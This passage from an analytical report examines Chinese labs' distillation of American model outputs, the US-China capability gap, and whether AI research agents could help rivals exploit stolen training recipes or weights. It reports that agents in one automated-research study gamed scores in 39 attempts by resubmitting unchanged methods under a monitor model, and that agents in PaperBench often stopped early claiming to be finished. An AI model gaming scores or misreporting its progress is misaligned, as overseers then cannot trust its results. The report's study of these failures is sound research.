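The best test would be to cut off the supply of American models' outputs and see whether the companies fall behind. Something like this may have begun in October. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new safeguards reduced the data taken from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this was measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

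If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are true, however, the companies switched from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed them to do so. That suggests the models' answers are worth some trouble to obtain, but not that the companies need them.

They could also pay people to write the examples. The Zyphra researcher points out that American developers spend billions of dollars on experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that China has plenty of such experts. Models are just cheaper and easier to work with. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a "temporary setback" if the shortcut disappears, mostly for independent laboratories, since large technology companies have more data of their own. This is a commentator's forecast, and nobody has yet observed the result.

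### How far behind Chinese models are

A common measure of the gap is the number of months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's performance. That number depends on the test. R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics after four months but was still far behind on short factual questions.

Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, so it depends less on any one of them. In April 2026, the organization used this index to find that Chinese companies had not fallen far behind and that open-weight models followed the leading models at a roughly constant distance. These findings overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tang Jie of Zhipu, however, has suggested that the gap between China and the United States may be widening.

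The true gap could be larger than these measures indicate. Lambert says that Chinese laboratories look somewhat closer than they are because they approach benchmarks differently. Epoch AI warns that distilled models in particular may do well on familiar tests but worse on others. Comparing release dates also understates the gap when a leading developer keeps its best model private.

Even an exact measurement of the lag would not show how much copying helped a company. Suppose two companies are each seven months behind, but without distillation one would be eight months behind and the other sixteen. Distillation saved the first company one month and the second nine, yet an outsider sees the same seven-month lag. Published research, skilled staff and the knowledge that something is possible also shorten the lag. Epoch AI thinks the gap has stayed stable mainly because the difference in computing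 power has not changed much.

A sudden narrowing of the gap between Chinese and American models after late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began, would be better evidence that the campaigns helped. Epoch AI's estimates show little sign of this, since the gap stayed roughly constant. However, reasoning models arrived at the same time, and Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without the American models' answers.

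### Between weights and recipes

A rival needs more skill to use copied answers than to run stolen weights. It must choose questions, judge the replies, train a model on them and notice if the model gets worse. But it doesn't need to know how the original model got its abilities, which is the hard part of a training recipe.

Two teams applied different methods to the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which allows an unusually direct comparison. ByteDance's version scored 30 per cent on AIME after the team's first attempt at DeepSeek's published recipe, and 50 per cent after the team improved it. DeepSeek trained its version on examples prepared with R1, and it scored 72.6 per cent. Hugging Face showed with its own data set that outsiders could also train models on such examples.

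The comparison favours distillation because R1's reasoning is public, whereas American developers hide much of their models' reasoning, and because the student was much smaller than its teacher. A laboratory that wants to match or beat the best American model cannot rely on having a far stronger teacher. Students occasionally overtake their teachers. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. But Anthropic controlled both models and knew how it had trained them.

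Outputs also go out of date, because newer models have abilities that older models' outputs don't reflect. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company that can switch this quickly gains a great deal from continued access, but also comes to depend on that access. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original research, much as stolen technology seems to have displaced research in East Germany. The Chinese laboratories' published work shows little sign of this so far.

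Distillation is probably the easiest way for a weaker rival to improve its own model. A university group did it on a small scale with 5,000 answers and a free base model. Such a group could now use an open-weight teacher such as Kimi K3 and read its full reasoning without hacking or opening a false account. Taking answers from a closed American model is worth the effort only where that model is clearly better than the free models.

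## AI agents as a substitute for skilled staff

A weaker rival can improve its model by training it on another model's answers, but it still needs people who can run the training and notice when something goes wrong. AI agents might do some of this work. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and work for hours or days without help. If agents can turn a stolen training recipe into code and fix the errors, a team without experts could use material that would otherwise be worthless to it.

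No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI agents can substitute for skilled staff in using a stolen recipe. The closest experiments have agents reproduce published research, improve a measured score or work on an open research question.

### Rebuilding experiments from a paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had up to 12 hours and one modest chip, and they could search the internet but not look at the original code. The researchers then ran each agent's code on a fresh machine, and another model checked the outcome against a list of requirements written with one of the original paper's authors. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements in total, such as that a certain experiment ran or that its results matched the paper's.

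The best agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.0 per cent. Most models often stopped early with a message that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and changed the instructions, OpenAI's o1 improved from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent.

Eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning, or were studying for one, tried some of the same papers. On three of them, the people scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work and o1 scored 26.6 per cent. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because only the best of their three attempts at each paper counted.

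This test is easier in one respect than using a stolen recipe, because the original authors supplied notes that clarified ambiguous points in their papers. The unsuccessful laser builders in Collins's study lacked that kind of help.

Agents have since improved a good deal, though it is hard to say how much. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reports that the model scored 93 on PaperBench, the highest in Alibaba's comparison with leading American models. But Alibaba ran the test itself, and The Decoder does not specify whether it used the full version or a much easier, simplified one that checks only the code, on which o1 had scored 43.4 per cent. The original code for almost all the papers is also online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might learn it during training.

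Alibaba also had Qwen3.8-Max reproduce a paper on choosing training data for reasoning models. According to the company, the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six main results in about five days. It then tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME 2024. One of the test's 30 problems is worth more than that, so the reproduction is the more impressive result. Alibaba chose to publish this demonstration, so it does not show how often such attempts fail.

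Agents did less well in UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which contains 93 reproduction tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. The tasks require agents to operate specialised simulation programs, and experts had first completed every one. UniPat AI tested ten combinations of model and agent software. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The best combination fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results, and all ten failed on the same 71.

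The average scores, which give credit for partial success, ranged from 28 to 59 per cent. Agents often built and ran much of a simulation but failed to establish that its output supported the paper's claim. Even when they got most of the work right, they seldom produced a complete result. Agents would therefore probably be less help with stolen hardware designs, such as those Linwei Ding took from Google, than with training code.

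### Work with a measurable goal

Agents perform best when a program can measure their progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task that the company gives to each new Claude model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

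Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved. A rival with this model could not make its own training 52 times as fast, especially if its engineers had already removed the obvious waste. The task does show rapid progress in a skill that rivals need to adapt someone else's code to their own chips.

Agents can also find faults. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little background. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The Tsinghua group that built GLM-130B spent months on faults in its training system, and an agent like this might have saved some of that time.

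Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could invent training methods and not just tune code. An alignment failure is undesirable behaviour by a model, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. The researchers chose ten such failures and small open-weight models that showed them. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

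1. Read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results.
2. Choose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another AI model that checks for forbidden shortcuts.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Receive a score from a separate program and share it with the other agents.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each test b:

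closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

- score_b is the trained model's result.
- baseline_b is the result before training.
- optimum_b is the best possible result.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. With two tests at 0.64 and 0.25, for example, the mean is the square root of 0.64 × 0.25, or 0.4. If any fraction is zero, the mean is zero, so an agent cannot score well by succeeding on one test and ignoring the others.

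For all ten failures, the best method also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on a larger model. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, the agents were cheap. Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips for training, while one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

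A smaller experiment is more relevant to a rival that holds a stolen model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on a behavioural test, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The agent came fairly close to Anthropic's result with only about 2,400 training examples. But the test covered only these ten failures, and people had already supplied the training method and the measure of success.

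### Research without a measurable goal

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without that support. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in a model's input data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for renting chips. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

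The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause. Eleven collaborators had answered a survey question beforehand about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve, and nine expected that they would.

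The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that none existed, which its reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

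Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. They had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave serious objections much the same weight as trivial ones.

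Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further trials with newer models.

Anthropic has measured research judgement more narrowly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It asked various models to suggest the next step, and another Claude model, which had access to the session's outcome, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20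 per cent of the time. Such advice is therefore most useful to a team that often chooses badly.

### Which parts of absorptive capacity agents supply

Of the three parts of absorptive capacity, the experiments suggest that agents are strongest at assimilation and at the practical side of application.

| Part of absorptive capacity | What agents do well | What they do less well |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising value | Finding and summarising related work | Choosing which idea deserves a large experiment |
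| Assimilating | Turning a written method into working code | Supplying a step that nobody has published |
| Applying | Running trials, repairing faults and raising a measured score | Judging whether a result is sound and when to change course |

The entry on unpublished steps is an inference, since none of these experiments tested it directly. Agents have learned from a vast amount of public material, so they can supply much of the know-how a newcomer lacks, but they are less likely to know a trick that only one developer has used.

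A stolen recipe makes up for some of these weaknesses. It shows which method worked, so the agents do not have to choose a research direction, the step at which they failed in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. If the thief also took the developer's test scores and training logs, the agents would have a target at each stage. Reproducing the recipe would then be more like the tasks they do best, so these records may be more useful to a rival with agents than to one without.

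Judgement still matters when a first attempt fails. The ByteDance team's first attempt at DeepSeek's published method fell well short of DeepSeek's result. An agent that behaved like those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment might have decided after one weak trial that the method did not work, even though DeepSeek's success with it was a good reason to continue.

False successes could also mislead a rival that relies on AI agents. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method, partly because the researchers looked for cheating. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. A rival without experienced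 staff would be even less likely to notice them. It might accept a mistaken result from a small validation experiment and then waste a full training run on it.

Scale also limits what agents can do. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each test means training a small model for half an hour, but some problems appear only in longer runs. In one of the Tsinghua group's trials, the loss diverged only after a week. However quickly an agent writes code, it can't repeat a week-long run on hundreds of chips very often.

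### Stolen weights as research labour

Most stolen knowledge is useful only to the extent that the thief can already absorb it. But a rival that steals the weights of a model that can do research also gains some of the labour that absorption requires. It could run many copies of the model and have them work on a stolen recipe, on published papers or on its own projects.

In Cohen and Levinthal's formula, a stolen recipe raises θ, the share of the leader's knowledge that gets out. A stolen model that works as a researcher raises γ, the share that the rival can absorb, and M, the rival's own research. Suppose again that the leader's knowledge is 100 and that T, the knowledge from outside the industry, is 0. The other numbers are invented too:

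| What the rival steals | M | γ | θ | Knowledge gained, M + γ × θ × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12 |
| The recipe | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 19 |
| The model | 15 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 21 |
| Both | 15 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 42 |

The recipe alone adds 7 and the model alone adds 9, but together they add 30. Losing both could therefore hurt a developer much more than the separate figures suggest.

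Banerjee imagines that OpenAI uses an unreleased model, "GPT-8", internally and that it makes OpenAI's research five times as fast. A country that stole the weights could speed up its own research fivefold, which he thinks would make it far easier to overtake the leader. He adds that a model that doesn't speed up research may be less valuable to steal.

The thief might not get the full factor of five, because part of any research project consists of waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, on this point. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by this factor:

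1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a model makes thinking and programming five times as fast, and these take up half of a project's time, the whole project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.7, times as fast. If they take up 80 per cent, it goes about 2.8 times as fast. A rival with few chips spends more of its time waiting for experiments, so the same stolen model speeds up its research less than it speeds up the developer's.

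The best-known forecast of such a theft is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025 with a supplement, the "Security Forecast". In the scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027, when that model has roughly tripled the pace of its developer's algorithmic progress. That date has not yet arrived, and no theft of this kind is publicly known.

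The part about faster research looks more plausible than it did in 2025. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and research across the whole company does not necessarily speed up as much as output per person. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic warned in its amended S-1, a document companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

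### Public models, chips and human direction

One reply to Banerjee's example is that a rival can get research agents without stealing anything, since the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 are free to download. Banerjee says that stolen weights would be worth little if public models were only a couple of months behind.

Anthropic's training-code task gives a rough idea of how much a delay could matter. The speed-up on this task rose from 3 to 52 times in 11 months, or by about 30 per cent a month if growth was steady. At that rate, a model four months behind would reach about 18 times, well below 52 but far above the 4 times that a skilled person reaches in a working day. Public agents may therefore already give a weak team most of the help it can use on routine engineering. This argument is weaker if a developer keeps a much better model private, as in Banerjee's example.

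Agents also need many chips, mainly for their experiments. Ai2's four trial runs to choose a learning rate for Olmo 3 took 36 hours and would cost about $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. An agent supervising the runs would have cost $144 at the $4 an hour in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A rival running a stolen model on a small cluster would pay more than that for supervision, but the trial runs would probably still cost far more. Agents can replace much of the engineers' work on such a project, but it would still need the same chips.

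The remaining objection is that people must still direct the agents. Chen and colleagues found that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own, which seems to weaken this objection, but people had already selected the problems, built the tests and written the rules. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they failed. Anthropic, which has an incentive to present its models as capable, also acknowledges large gaps in their judgement when they choose goals.

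The need for human direction has the most direct experimental support of the three replies. It applies more to new research than to following a detailed recipe, and it may weaken as models improve. The shortage of chips would probably last longer. Better agents produce more ideas worth testing, so a rival with many agents but few chips would have to leave most of them untested.

For now, agents seem most useful to a rival that has some experienced researchers but too few engineers. The researchers can decide which trials to run and which results to believe, while the agents do most of the programming and repairs. A team without such researchers could get much further with a stolen recipe than it could have two years ago, but it would still struggle to tell whether a failed trial meant the recipe was wrong, its own data were unsuitable or the agent had made a mistake.
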